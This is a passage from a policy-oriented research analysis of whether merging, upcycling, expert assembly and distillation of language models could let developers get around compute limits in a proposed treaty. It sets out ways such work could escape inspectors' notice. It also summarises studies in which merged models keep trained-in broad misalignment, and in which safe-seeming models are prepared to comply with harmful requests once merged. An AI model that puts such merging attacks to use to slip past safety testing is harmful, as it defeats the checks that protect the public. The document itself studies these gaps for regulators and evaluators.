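Averaging the more heavily trained branches ruined the model, while assembly with BAR kept nearly all of the experts' capability. BAR scored 56.2 on mathematics, against 55.8 for the mathematics expert alone, and 49.9 on code, against 50.4 for the code expert. Full joint retraining still scored higher overall, mainly because of its 59.6 on code. Morrison and colleagues did not equalize training compute across these methods, and a BAR expert takes more compute to train than a dense branch, so the table is better evidence of how much capability each method keeps than of how efficiently it uses compute.

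*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) directly compares combined specialists with a single model at equal training compute, though the models are small and the study has only one author. Kumaresan trained three specialists for 2,000 steps each, one per subject, and trained a single model from the same base model for 6,000 steps on all three subjects. Kumaresan then trained a router for 500 steps to combine the specialists' predictions. The combination had 0.47% lower loss than the single model at 410 million weights and 0.34% lower at 1 billion, which is practically a tie. It runs every specialist on every token, so it is an ensemble with a learned router.

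Kumaresan also measured specialization, meaning how much each specialist improved on its own subject. Across six settings, each extra percentage point of specialization added about 0.8 points to the combination's lead over the best specialist. Specialization is a problem for averaging, however. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes failed merges to branches that moved into incompatible regions, and its method trains each branch on a mixture of subjects to prevent this. A developer who plans to assemble branches rather than average them has a reason to let them specialize.

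There seems to be a limit to how long specialists can train separately before combining them becomes less effective. In Kumaresan's smallest model, the combination's improvement over the ancestor peaked at 17.7% after 5,000 steps per specialist and fell to 14.7% after 20,000. Freezing the first four layers reduced the decline, leaving an improvement of 17.0%. The branches in the treaty example would train for far longer, and these results don't show whether combining them would still work.

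### Upcycling a single parent

Upcycling combines copies of one parent model, so it doesn't pool the compute of several branches. It still matters for a treaty, because the per-run rule would let a developer train a dense model up to the legal limit, expand it into a mixture of experts and train it again.

Upcycling dates from 2022 and is now routine enough to be included in standard software. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version in which the new network starts with exactly the same output as its dense parent. It is less clear whether upcycling saves compute. According to Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, the original 2022 work found a large saving. A network trained from scratch would have needed 2.4 trillion tokens to catch up with an upcycled one whose parent was trained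 on 2 trillion tokens and which was trained on 0.4 trillion more after upcycling. A 2024 study of the OLMoE models found that training from scratch caught up much sooner.

Liew and colleagues explained the disagreement by training many combinations, with parents of up to 1 billion weights and networks of up to 7 billion. They found that the loss follows this formula:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

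L is the loss, D₁ the number of tokens used to train the dense parent and D₂ the number used after upcycling. A, E and the α's are fitted constants. Training the parent on more tokens gives the upcycled network a better start, but it brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so later training helps less. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a heavily trained parent already sit near a good solution, which makes it hard for them to diverge and specialize.

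According to the fitted values, doubling the data after upcycling a parent trained on 100 billion tokens reduces the data-dependent part of the loss by about 4%, compared with about 11% for a network trained from scratch. The upcycled network starts ahead, but the network trained from scratch gradually overtakes it.

With a 1-billion-weight parent and eight experts, the estimated crossover is about 4 billion tokens. A network trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens matches an upcycled one whose parent trained on 4 billion and which then trained on 4 billion more. The crossover comes earlier for larger models. By these estimates, a developer with no trained model does better to train the final network directly.

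If this holds at large scale, upcycling is a poor way around a treaty limit. A developer who used 10^24 FLOP on a parent and another 10^24 on the upcycled network might do no better than one who trained a mixture of experts in a single lawful run of 10^24. The count-once rule would count the upcycled network as 2 × 10^24 and so overstate its capability. This assumes that the two stages are of similar length. Upcycling can save a lot of compute when someone else has trained the parent for much longer. For example, in Lou and colleagues' comparison, the network trained from scratch averaged 20.7 after 500 billion tokens, less than half the score of the ordinary upcycled network.

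Adding experts may not help either. In *Router Upcycling* (2025), going from 8 to 16 experts reduced the average score from 45.8 to 42.5. Liew and colleagues, however, found that more experts lowered the loss. The two studies used different measures and training recipes, and it isn't clear which result would hold for a larger model.

### Assembling parents from different training runs

All the branches discussed so far came from a common ancestor. In *Symphony-MoE*, Wang, Peng and Yu (2025) tried to assemble experts from models with different training histories. They fine-tuned four specialists from three of Alibaba's models. The general and mathematics specialists came from Qwen2.5, and the other two came from Qwen2.5-Coder and the older Qwen2.

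The main obstacle is that two models can store similar features in different places. The order of the neurons within a feed-forward layer doesn't affect the output, so separately trained models end up with different orders. Wang, Peng and Yu ran the same text through all four models, recorded which neurons responded, and reordered each model's neurons to match those of the general specialist. They then merged the attention layers and trained the whole network for six passes over 5 billion tokens.

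With parents of 1.5 billion weights, the assembled network averaged 44.1 on five tests, compared with 41.0 for the best parent. Without the reordering, it scored 33.9, worse than any parent. The additional training may explain some of the gain over the best parent, but a network upcycled with an existing method scored only 41.1.

This suggests that specialists from different training runs can be combined, at least when the models are small and have identical architectures. The evidence is weaker for models from unrelated developers, because one company made all three starting models. Kumaresan tested a milder mismatch, starting the specialists from different points in the same training run. The combined model's improvement over its base model fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%, but the router's choice of specialist became less certain.

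### How much a per-run rule would still see

For an inspector, the biggest difference between these methods is how much training happens after the developer combines the parent models. The per-run rule counts that training but not the training used to make the parents.

| Method | Training after the parents are combined | Share of all tokens since the common ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | None | 0% |
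| FlexOlmo | None, or the router on 5 billion tokens | 0% or 1% |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Whole network, 80 billion tokens | 15% |
| DivMoE | Whole network, 500 billion tokens | 93% |
| Upcycling | Whole network | 100% |

Other designs also need little training after assembly. BAR trains only a router. According to *MixtureKit* (2025), Branch-Train-Stitch leaves the experts intact and mainly trains light layers that connect them.

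In the treaty example, the five branches used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after the ancestor. If the developer assembled them and kept Branch-Train-MiX's proportions, the final stage would take about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would see a run that large, but the per-run rule would allow it because it is below the limit of 10^24 FLOP, even though the network's total training compute would be about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

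Under MIRI's draft, a developer would not have to report training a router like FlexOlmo's, even if the parent models were scaled up to 70 billion weights each. The merged network would use about 200 billion weights per token, so training the router on 5 billion tokens would take at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Inspectors would see the five branches but might never learn that someone had joined them.

DivMoE is much easier to regulate. If its joint stage used the full 10^24 FLOP, the branches before it would have used less than a tenth as much, and the per-run rule would leave little compute uncounted apart from the ancestor's. But FlexOlmo, BAR and the frozen-expert test in Branch-Train-MiX suggest that good results don't require a long joint stage, so the limit may not automatically constrain assembly.

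A per-run rule is therefore reasonable for upcycling, but it leaves a gap for separately trained experts. The largest-parent rule has the same gap, since it counts only one of the five branches in the treaty example. In tests by Shi and colleagues and by Kumaresan, the combined branches performed at least as well as joint training with the same FLOP.

### The untested case

Those tests used parents of at most 7 billion weights, a tenth of the size in the treaty example. Liew and colleagues note that developers have upcycled larger networks, but those cases provide little evidence about joining branches that learned different things.

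In FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX, the common ancestor also received a larger share of the training, with more than two thirds of all tokens used before branching. In the treaty example, the ancestor receives 14%, and each branch then trains for longer than the ancestor did. Li and colleagues tested ancestors with so small a share, but in ensembles of small models rather than a single assembled network.

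The small experiment proposed for weight averaging could also cover this case. It already produces five branches in the right proportions, which the experimenter could assemble with a FlexOlmo-style router and with a longer joint stage. FlexOlmo's full method would require training the branches beside a frozen copy of the ancestor. The experimenter would compare the results with an upcycled copy of the ancestor, trained jointly on all five subjects until it had used the same total compute. That extra run would cost about $2,500 at MIRI's price.

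The result with only a router matters most. If that network matched the jointly trained one, a developer could get the benefit of nearly three times the legal compute without any large run after the branches, and inspectors would not detect this under either the per-run rule or the largest-parent rule. If the network performed poorly without a long joint stage, inspectors could catch most of the problem by monitoring that stage.

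## Whether narrow specialists can be merged into a broad hazardous capability

A compute limit treats all training alike, regardless of what the model learns. Suppose a developer takes an ancestor trained with 10^23 FLOP and trains five specialists from it with 10^22 FLOP each. The merged model's total is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the ancestor counts once and 5.5 × 10^23 if it counts five times. Both totals are within a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If each specialist were harmless alone but the five together could help cause a catastrophe, no method of counting their compute would reveal the danger.

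How realistic it is to merge narrow specialists into a broad hazardous capability depends on what merging does to the parent models' skills. The merged model might only keep each skill. It might also manage tasks that need two of the skills at once, which is harder. The most worrying possibility is that it gains a general ability no parent had. The evidence is strongest for the first of these outcomes and weakest for the last.

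### Keeping each parent's skill

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a commercial model of 111 billion weights built partly by merging. Cohere trained six experts from one instruction-following model, one each for code, mathematics, safety, multilingual text, answering from retrieved documents, and general use with long inputs. It averaged them, trained six new experts from the result using rewards and preferences between answers, and averaged those. Staff chose each expert's share of the average by trial and error, and more elaborate merging methods brought no significant improvement.

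The averaged model scored on average only 1.8% below the experts, with the largest loss in code. A little more training at a low learning rate brought many scores to or above the experts' level.

Cohere also reports "collisions", in which adding one expert made the model worse at another's subject. Even small differences in how the experts' training data was formatted could cause them. In response, the company gave every expert some data from the other subjects, and it concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than how good each one was. Someone merging specialists downloaded from strangers couldn't arrange for them to be trained this way.

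A small average drop can also hide a large loss. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested merging on six specialists that researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities had trained from one model of 35 billion weights. Each specialist went through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, so it moved much further from the shared model than the branches in most merging studies. The table gives average scores across the six subjects. The drops are calculated from those scores:

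| Model | Average score | Drop from the specialists | Share of the specialists' gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 70.10 | 4.8% | 0% |
| Plain average | 70.96 | 3.7% | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 3.1% | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 2.8% | 42.3% |
| Six separate specialists | 73.67 | 0% | 100% |

The TIES merge is only 2.8% below the specialists, but the starting model, with no specialist training, is only 4.8% below them. The merge therefore lost more than half of what the specialists had learned. Cohere's similar figure of 1.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how much its experts had improved on their shared starting model.

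The plain average scored below the starting model on general reasoning and on tasks that require using tools over many steps. Liang and colleagues looked at models partway between the starting model and each specialist. Most of the gain in business knowledge appeared close to the starting model, but the gains in reasoning and tool use appeared only near the specialist's weights. Averaging seven sets of weights leaves the merged model far from all six specialists. If hazardous skills resemble long tool-using tasks more than recalled knowledge, plain averaging may be a poor way to preserve them, though this evidence comes from only one set of specialists.

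### Using two skills at once

A model can do well on separate tests of mathematics and code without being able to use code to solve a mathematical problem. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, tested exactly this combination. They trained two adapters, which are small sets of added weights, for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. One adapter learned mathematics and the other learned programming. The test consisted of 1,319 word problems with awkwardly large numbers, which the model had to solve by writing a short program:

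| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| Code specialist | 8.0% |
| Mathematics specialist | 14.2% |
| One model trained on both data sets | 18.8% |
| Merged specialists | 21.1% |

The code specialist solved about 2 percentage points more of the problems than the base model, and the mathematics specialist about 8 points more. If both specialists could still solve every problem the base model could, together they covered at most 16% of the problems. The merged model solved 21%, so on at least 5% of the problems it succeeded where both specialists failed.

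This is good evidence that merging can combine two skills, but it has limits. Only one merging method beat joint training, and it used a sample of both data sets to learn how much of each model to use in every layer. TIES and DARE did worse than joint training. Part of the merged model's advantage also came from answering in the right format. The merged models answered with a program more than 99% of the time, while the jointly trained model sometimes failed to.

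The method also did worse when Prabhakar and colleagues merged more than two parents. They had no practical task that clearly required three skills, so they trained adapters on three versions of a simple word-counting task, each in a different format, and tested the merged model on new formats. Every merging method did worse than joint training. A catastrophic project would presumably need many skills, so this failure may matter more than the success with two, although formats are a weak substitute for skills.

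In a larger experiment, Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, merged a Thai-language model with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Both had 70 billion weights and came from Meta's Llama 3 family. The merged model's early layers came mostly from the reasoning model and its last layers mostly from the Thai one.

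| Model | Mathematics problems in Thai | Replies in proper Thai | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai parent | 60.9% | 98.8% | 54.0 |
| Reasoning parent | 78.7% | 19.0% | 67.8 |
| Direct merge | 67.9% | 90.8% | 63.9 |
| Thai parent with fine-tuning, no merge | 67.9% | 98.6% | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then merge | 83.5% | 96.0% | 76.5 |

The final model beat both parents on mathematics in Thai and still replied in Thai. Merging the parents directly had produced a model that did worse overall than the reasoning parent. The improvement came from fine-tuning the Thai parent before the merge on about 24,000 examples, including 6,500 Thai problems with English reasoning. Those examples directly taught the model to combine Thai with reasoning, so the result can't be credited to merging alone. The final model still scored below the reasoning parent on programming problems.

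The fine-tuning took at most 60 GPU-hours on H100 chips and cost $120. Sixty GPU-hours is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the conversion in MIRI's draft, or one-fiftieth of the amount a developer would have to report. A small run can therefore turn a disappointing merge into a useful one, and inspectors who watch only large runs would miss it.

Neither experiment shows that merging was necessary. A person, or a program that manages several models, could ask one specialist to work out the mathematics and another to write the code. If that works equally well, the danger comes from having both specialists available, and a rule about merging would not reduce it. A merge is more likely to help when the skills have to interact at every step, as when a model reasons in a language it handles poorly.

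### Gaining an ability no parent had

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), Zhou and Rodolà studied abilities that emerge from training without being its goal. Their main example is a set of adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers. One parent adapter learned to classify activations, and the other learned to answer questions about a model's instructions. A third adapter was trained on both tasks together.

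The adapters were tested on extracting a secret word that developers had trained a model to conceal, a task none of the adapters had been trained on. The jointly trained adapter succeeded on 23.7% of the prompts, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà tried many weighted merges of the two parents, which succeeded on 6.2% to 12.6% of the prompts. The best merge kept 84% of the joint adapter's ability to classify activations, which the adapters had been trained to do, but only 53% of its ability to find the secret word.

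They explain the failure geometrically. Write Δ for the change that training made to the base model's weights. A weighted merge can only produce changes of this form:

Δ_merged = a × Δ_1 + b × Δ_2

The best choice of a and b reproduced 30–37% of the joint adapter's change, measured by its squared size. Choosing separate values for each part of the network raised this to only 33–40%. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added the missing part back, the success rate rose almost linearly to 23.7%. Joint training had moved the weights in directions that neither parent's training had taken, so a better weighting would not have solved the problem. Interference was not the cause either, because the two parents' changes barely overlapped.

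This result counts against the idea that harmless specialists could add up to a broad new ability, but it covers only one ability in small adapters. It is compatible with the result for mathematics and code, because a word problem splits neatly into reasoning and programming, and each parent supplied one of them. Finding the secret word apparently didn't split that way. A merge may therefore be able to do a hazardous task that divides into skills the parents already have, even if it can't produce a new general ability.

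Training after the merge could also remove the restriction, because gradient steps can move the weights in any direction. Inspectors would then at least have a training run to examine, though it might be small.

### What merging does to safeguards

A merge can also make a model more dangerous by weakening its refusal to help with harmful requests, even if it adds no new skill. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with models that had been trained narrowly on bad medical or risky financial advice. The training had made them broadly misaligned, so they gave harmful answers on many subjects. Merging the medical and financial models preserved 83–96% of the broad misalignment at every mixture they tried. Merging either kind of model equally with a benign adapter left almost none.

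Merging in a benign adapter reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced the narrow harm. With 40% of the weight on the benign adapter, one model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A tester who checked only general behavior might therefore pass a model that was still harmful in the subject it had been trained on. The merging method also affected how much misalignment remained. With 10% of the weight on the other adapter, a linear merge kept 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%, though TIES also removed more of the trained behavior.

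A merged model can also behave badly even if every parent behaves well, so testing the parents is no substitute for testing the merged model. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that each refuse harmful requests but comply once merged.

Merging can also improve safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version restored some of the safety that fine-tuning had removed, while performance on the new task improved. Cohere merged in a safety expert model, but credits the training after the merges with the biggest effect on safe and helpful answers.

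None of these studies tests whether merging specialists produces a catastrophic capability. The closest is *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed between 60% and 62% as the base model's share of the merge varied from 10% to 90%. But the merge combined an instruction-tuned model with its own base, and the two presumably contained much the same knowledge. The result is mildly reassuring about that kind of merge and has little bearing on merges of specialists in different subjects.

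### Distilling specialists into one model

Developers now have a more effective way to consolidate specialists, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own answers to questions from every subject. The developer measures how likely the specialist in each subject would have been to choose each token of the student's answer, then trains the student to match those likelihoods. The student learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to, which it wouldn't encounter if it only copied the specialists' finished answers.

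Several laboratories have reported using this method to combine broad sets of skills. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. The method also works across quite different kinds of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one teacher for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness and safety.

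Liang and colleagues' distillation recipe recovered 97.0% of the gain from the same six specialists, compared with 42.3% for TIES. The student's score was at least 98.9% of the corresponding specialist's in every subject, and it outscored the visual perception specialist.

Distillation doesn't always work well. A basic version recovered only 30.0%, less than TIES. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that a student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, because feedback on following instructions outweighed feedback on mathematics. It proposed rescaling the feedback from each subject. These comparisons also mainly measure whether skills are kept, and they provide no evidence that distillation creates an ability none of the teachers had. However, a distilled student isn't confined to weighted mixtures of its teachers' weights, so the geometric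 limit that Zhou and Rodolà found would not apply to it.

Liang and colleagues combined merging with distillation. Their student started as an equal average of the shared model and all six specialists, and a later stage averaged in the weakest subject's specialist again. Under a rule that counted parents' compute only when their weights entered a model, the compute of all six specialists would count toward the student's total. The developer could avoid that by starting the student from the shared model instead. In the paper's tests, this change reduced recovery before the later stage from 91.3% to 71.4%, which is still far better than any of the weight merges.

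A rule aimed only at merged weights would therefore make consolidation somewhat less effective without preventing it, since the compute used to train teachers would still not be counted, as under the EU guidelines. The distillation itself might also go unnoticed. Liang and colleagues used about 585 H100 GPU-hours, which by MIRI's conversion is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the reporting level in MIRI's draft. This adds to the case for counting teachers' compute as well as parents'.

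### Lower thresholds for hazardous subjects

Regulators could instead set a lower threshold for models trained on dangerous subjects, as the United States briefly did. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The order did not ban anything. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

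A threshold a thousand times lower makes sense for such models because they can be useful in biology without a chatbot's vast general training. But the word "primarily" creates a problem for merged models. Suppose the biology branch in the five-branch example trained on biological sequences. Those sequences would make up about 56% of all the tokens that went into that branch, so the lower threshold would apply. After the developer averaged the branch with the other four, the sequences would make up only 17% of the merged model's training data, and the lower threshold would no longer apply. The merged model might still have much of the biological skill.

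A treaty could close this gap by covering any model made from a covered parent through merging or distillation. It would also need to add up the biological training compute of related branches, since a developer could otherwise divide that training among several models, each just under 10^23.

It is harder to decide whether the lower threshold should include the common ancestor's compute. If it does, the threshold covers almost any 70-billion-weight model fine-tuned on biology, including harmless ones for medical students, because a model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP after about 240 billion tokens. If only the specialized training counts, the threshold misses specialists like the Thai model, whose fine-tuning used about a five-hundredth of 10^23 FLOP. The order avoided this choice for sequence models by testing what their training data mainly consisted of, but that test wouldn't work for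 specialists built from chatbots.

A list of dangerous subjects also can't anticipate every dangerous combination. Some combinations may involve ordinary skills such as programming, planning and fluent writing, and a regulator couldn't sensibly apply a special threshold to all of these. Lower thresholds therefore seem worthwhile for a few well-defined kinds of data. For combinations of ordinary skills, testing the finished model is probably more useful than any threshold, even though the test comes after the model exists.

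### An evaluation with harmless substitutes

Researchers could test most of this without dangerous material. They could invent a human language, a programming language and the rules of a complicated game, so that none of them could have been in the ancestor's training data. They would train one specialist on each, then set tasks that need one, two or all three of these skills. A task that needs all three might be to follow instructions in the invented human language to write a program in the invented programming language that plays the game.

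They would test the following on the same tasks:

- each specialist alone, with as many attempts as the combined systems get
- the specialists working in turn, with a program passing material between them
- a weight average, with and without a little further training
- a mixture of experts assembled from the specialists
- a student distilled from the specialists
- a single model trained jointly with the same total compute

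Repeated attempts matter because a specialist sometimes solves a problem by luck on a second try, which could make a merged model appear to solve something new. The researchers would also vary how long the specialists trained and add more invented subjects, since the evidence of combined skills comes mostly from pairs. A set of tasks unlike anything in the training data would show whether a merged model had gained a broader ability.

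Government evaluators could then repeat the comparison in a secure facility, using real specialists and restricted tests of hazardous capabilities. They would need to publish only whether the merged or distilled model did better than the specialists working in turn, and by how much. If it did no better, a treaty should focus on who can obtain the specialists, because forbidding the merge would do little to reduce the danger. If it did much better, and its lead grew as the evaluators added specialists, a limit on total compute would be inadequate even if it counted the compute used to train every parent model. The treaty would then need to require tests of merged models whose total compute is well below the limit.

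## Whether merging needs a common ancestor, and whether the ancestor can be detected

Almost every successful weight average described so far combined models that branched from a common ancestor. If averaging works only between such models, a merged model is evidence that either one developer planned its parents together or several developers built on the same released model. An inspector applying the count-once rule also needs to know about the ancestor.

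### Why averaging unrelated networks fails

Each layer of a neural network consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on. The order of the neurons within a layer doesn't affect the network's output, as long as each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. This property is called permutation symmetry. Let W₁ stand for the incoming weights of a layer, W₂ for its outgoing weights, σ for the function each neuron applies, and P for any reordering of the neurons. Then, for every input x:

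(W₂ Pᵀ) σ(P W₁ x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

The two sides are equal because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result, and Pᵀ then restores their original order.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how this affects averaging. Suppose two developers each train such a network to return the absolute value of a number, so that 3 gives 3 and −5 gives 5. Each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

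| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into neuron 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight into neuron 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight out of neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight out of neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Output for −5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In model A, the first neuron responds to positive numbers and the second to negative ones. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both models do their task perfectly, but when they are averaged, the incoming weights cancel and the output is zero for every input. Swapping model B's neurons first would have made the two models identical, and averaging them would have changed nothing.

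Two models that start from different random weights have practically no chance of ending up with their neurons in the same order, even if they learn from the same text. Each of the 32 feed-forward layers in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, has 11,008 neurons, and the number of ways to order the neurons in one layer has nearly 40,000 digits. Branches mostly avoid this mismatch because pre-training fixes which neuron does what, and fine-tuning tends to preserve that, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

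### Loss barriers and the first alignment methods

Researchers call two models linearly mode connected if every weighted average of them performs about as well as the models themselves. They measure the failure of this condition with the loss barrier:

barrier = max over λ of L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − ½ [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

L is the loss, θ_A and θ_B are the two models' weights, and λ, which runs from 0 to 1, is model A's share of the average. The barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between the models, minus the mean of the two models' losses. In the example, if L is the mean squared error on the inputs 3 and −5, both models have a loss of zero and their equal average has a loss of (9 + 25) / 2 = 17, so the barrier is 17.

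The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020). Frankle and colleagues copied a network partway through training, trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and measured the barrier between them. Standard image-recognition models became stable early in training, meaning that copies made after that point ended up linearly connected. A common ancestor therefore doesn't have to be a finished model, at least for image recognition. Treaty checks limited to finished or published ancestors could miss branches that split off early in a run.

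*Model soups* (2022) put connectivity between relatives to practical use, and its averages of fine-tuned models often beat the best single one.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried to remove the need for a common ancestor. Other researchers had conjectured that separately trained networks differ mainly in the order of their neurons. If so, reordering one network to match the other should make them safe to average. One of their algorithms takes each layer in turn, compares every neuron in one model's layer with every neuron in the other's, and picks the pairing with the greatest total similarity. Each new pairing changes the comparison in neighboring layers, so the algorithm repeats until nothing improves. This algorithm produced the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, a common type of image model, on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. But they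 also found a counterexample to the idea that reordering always suffices.

Merging more than two unrelated models is harder. Git Re-Basin aligns each model with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average is likely to be a bad model until the others are aligned with each other. The paper instead merges models in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, so eight models take three rounds. Another option is to align all the models to one reference model, but according to the Gladia research group's overview, the choice of reference is arbitrary and can change the results by double digits.

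A newer approach, from *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026), reorders one network's neurons so that each model's weights respond as little as possible to the other's activity, instead of trying to make the two models similar. The two computations can then run side by side in one set of weights, and the merged network behaves much like an ensemble of its parents. Very wide networks do this without reordering, but one image model needed 16 times its normal width. With reordering, less extra width was enough.

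Ito and colleagues also merged networks that had learned different things, such as one trained on handwritten digits and another on pictures of clothing. Similarity matching works poorly on such pairs because many neurons have no counterpart in the other network. This kind of merge is more worrying for a treaty than merging two models with the same training, because unrelated specialists have more to add to each other. So far it works only in small image networks. It may also need spare capacity in the weights, which a language model trained on trillions of tokens might not have.

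### Aligning separately trained language models

Reordering neurons isn't enough to align transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention layers contain several parallel heads, which can also come in any order. A developer can transform some weights inside a head and undo the change in others, or rotate the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, as long as every layer's weights are rotated to match. None of these changes affects a model's output, but averaging the weights of two models that differ in any of these ways can produce a model that works badly.

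In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues handled most of these differences together. They aligned the two models by comparing weights, then trained the alignment to lower the averaged model's loss. The barrier fell to zero for small image transformers. For two six-layer GPT-2-type language models, it fell from 4.35 with plain averaging to 0.41. With reordering alone, it fell only to 1.58, which shows that the rotations matter too. They also connected image transformers of different widths, so the parents don't always have to be the same size.

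Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to models about as large as those in most merging studies. They transformed both models instead of fitting one to the other. The table includes perplexity on Wikipedia text, for which lower is better:

| Pair | Barrier, plain averaging | Barrier, aligned | Parents' perplexity | Worst aligned mixture |
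|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The alignment takes little compute. For the two largest pairs, it took about a day on four A6000 graphics cards and used about 164 million tokens, or roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual formula. That is about a two-thousandth of the compute used to train one of the larger Pythia models. With 70-billion-weight parents, the same number of tokens would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the amount that MIRI's draft would require a developer to report.

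There are reasons to doubt that these merged models are useful. The barrier for the OLMo pair still more than quadruples the model's perplexity. The barriers for the Pythia pairs are probably understated, because Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia text and tested it on more Wikipedia text. A mixture of 90% of one 6.9-billion-weight model and 10% of the other had a perplexity of 9.7, well below either parent's, presumably because the mixture had adapted to Wikipedia and the parents had not. The worst mixture's perplexity is 20% higher than the parents' but 62% higher than that of the 90/10 mixture.

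Results on other tests were much worse. The original Pythia model with 1 billion weights answered 57% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 29% for the plain average and 37% for the aligned average. On a test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%, the original scored 71%, the plain average 54% and the aligned average 56%. Li and Shen didn't train on these tasks, and they suggest that a longer alignment might preserve more.

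It is also unclear how unrelated the Pythia models are. In each pair, one model was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Li and Shen call them independently trained but do not report whether they began from different random weights. *Pythia* (2023) reports training one copy of each model, rather than several with different random seeds, because of the expense. If the two models in a pair did share a starting point, it wasn't enough for plain averaging, which failed badly, but it might have made the alignment easier.

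For language models, plain averaging still requires a common ancestor. Aligned averaging doesn't require one in principle, but nobody has shown that it can produce a large language model at least as good as its parents. This could change fairly quickly, since the largest language models aligned this way went from six layers to 7 billion weights in about a year. A developer could also start from a damaged average and train it further. A treaty body can treat common ancestry as a practical requirement for now, but should not write it into the definition of a merged model.

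### Methods that never needed an ancestor

Ensembles combine outputs, so the order of neurons within each member doesn't matter. If the ensemble picks the best finished answer, its members don't need the same architecture or vocabulary. In an assembled mixture of experts, each expert keeps its own neurons, so they can't cancel out. But all the experts have to read and write the same internal signals, so Symphony-MoE had to reorder its specialists' neurons before combining them.

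Distillation copies no weights, so it doesn't need a common ancestor either. In a related effect called subliminal learning, a teacher model that prefers a certain animal can pass on that preference through lists of numbers that never mention animals. Early experiments had suggested that this worked only if the teacher and student had started from the same weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning also happens between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though the effect was far weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% of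 students did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Shared ancestry therefore helps this kind of transfer too, but a developer can transfer ordinary skills without it.

A group that wants its models to look unrelated can therefore start them from different random weights and combine them by distillation. A treaty that counted compute only for models with a detected common ancestor would encourage this.

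### How a test of independence works

The symmetry that makes unrelated models hard to average also makes it easy to tell when models are related. When two models start from independent random weights, neuron 500 in the first is no more likely to resemble neuron 500 in the second than to resemble any other neuron there. When two models branch from a common ancestor, neuron 500 usually still has roughly the same function in both.

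Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

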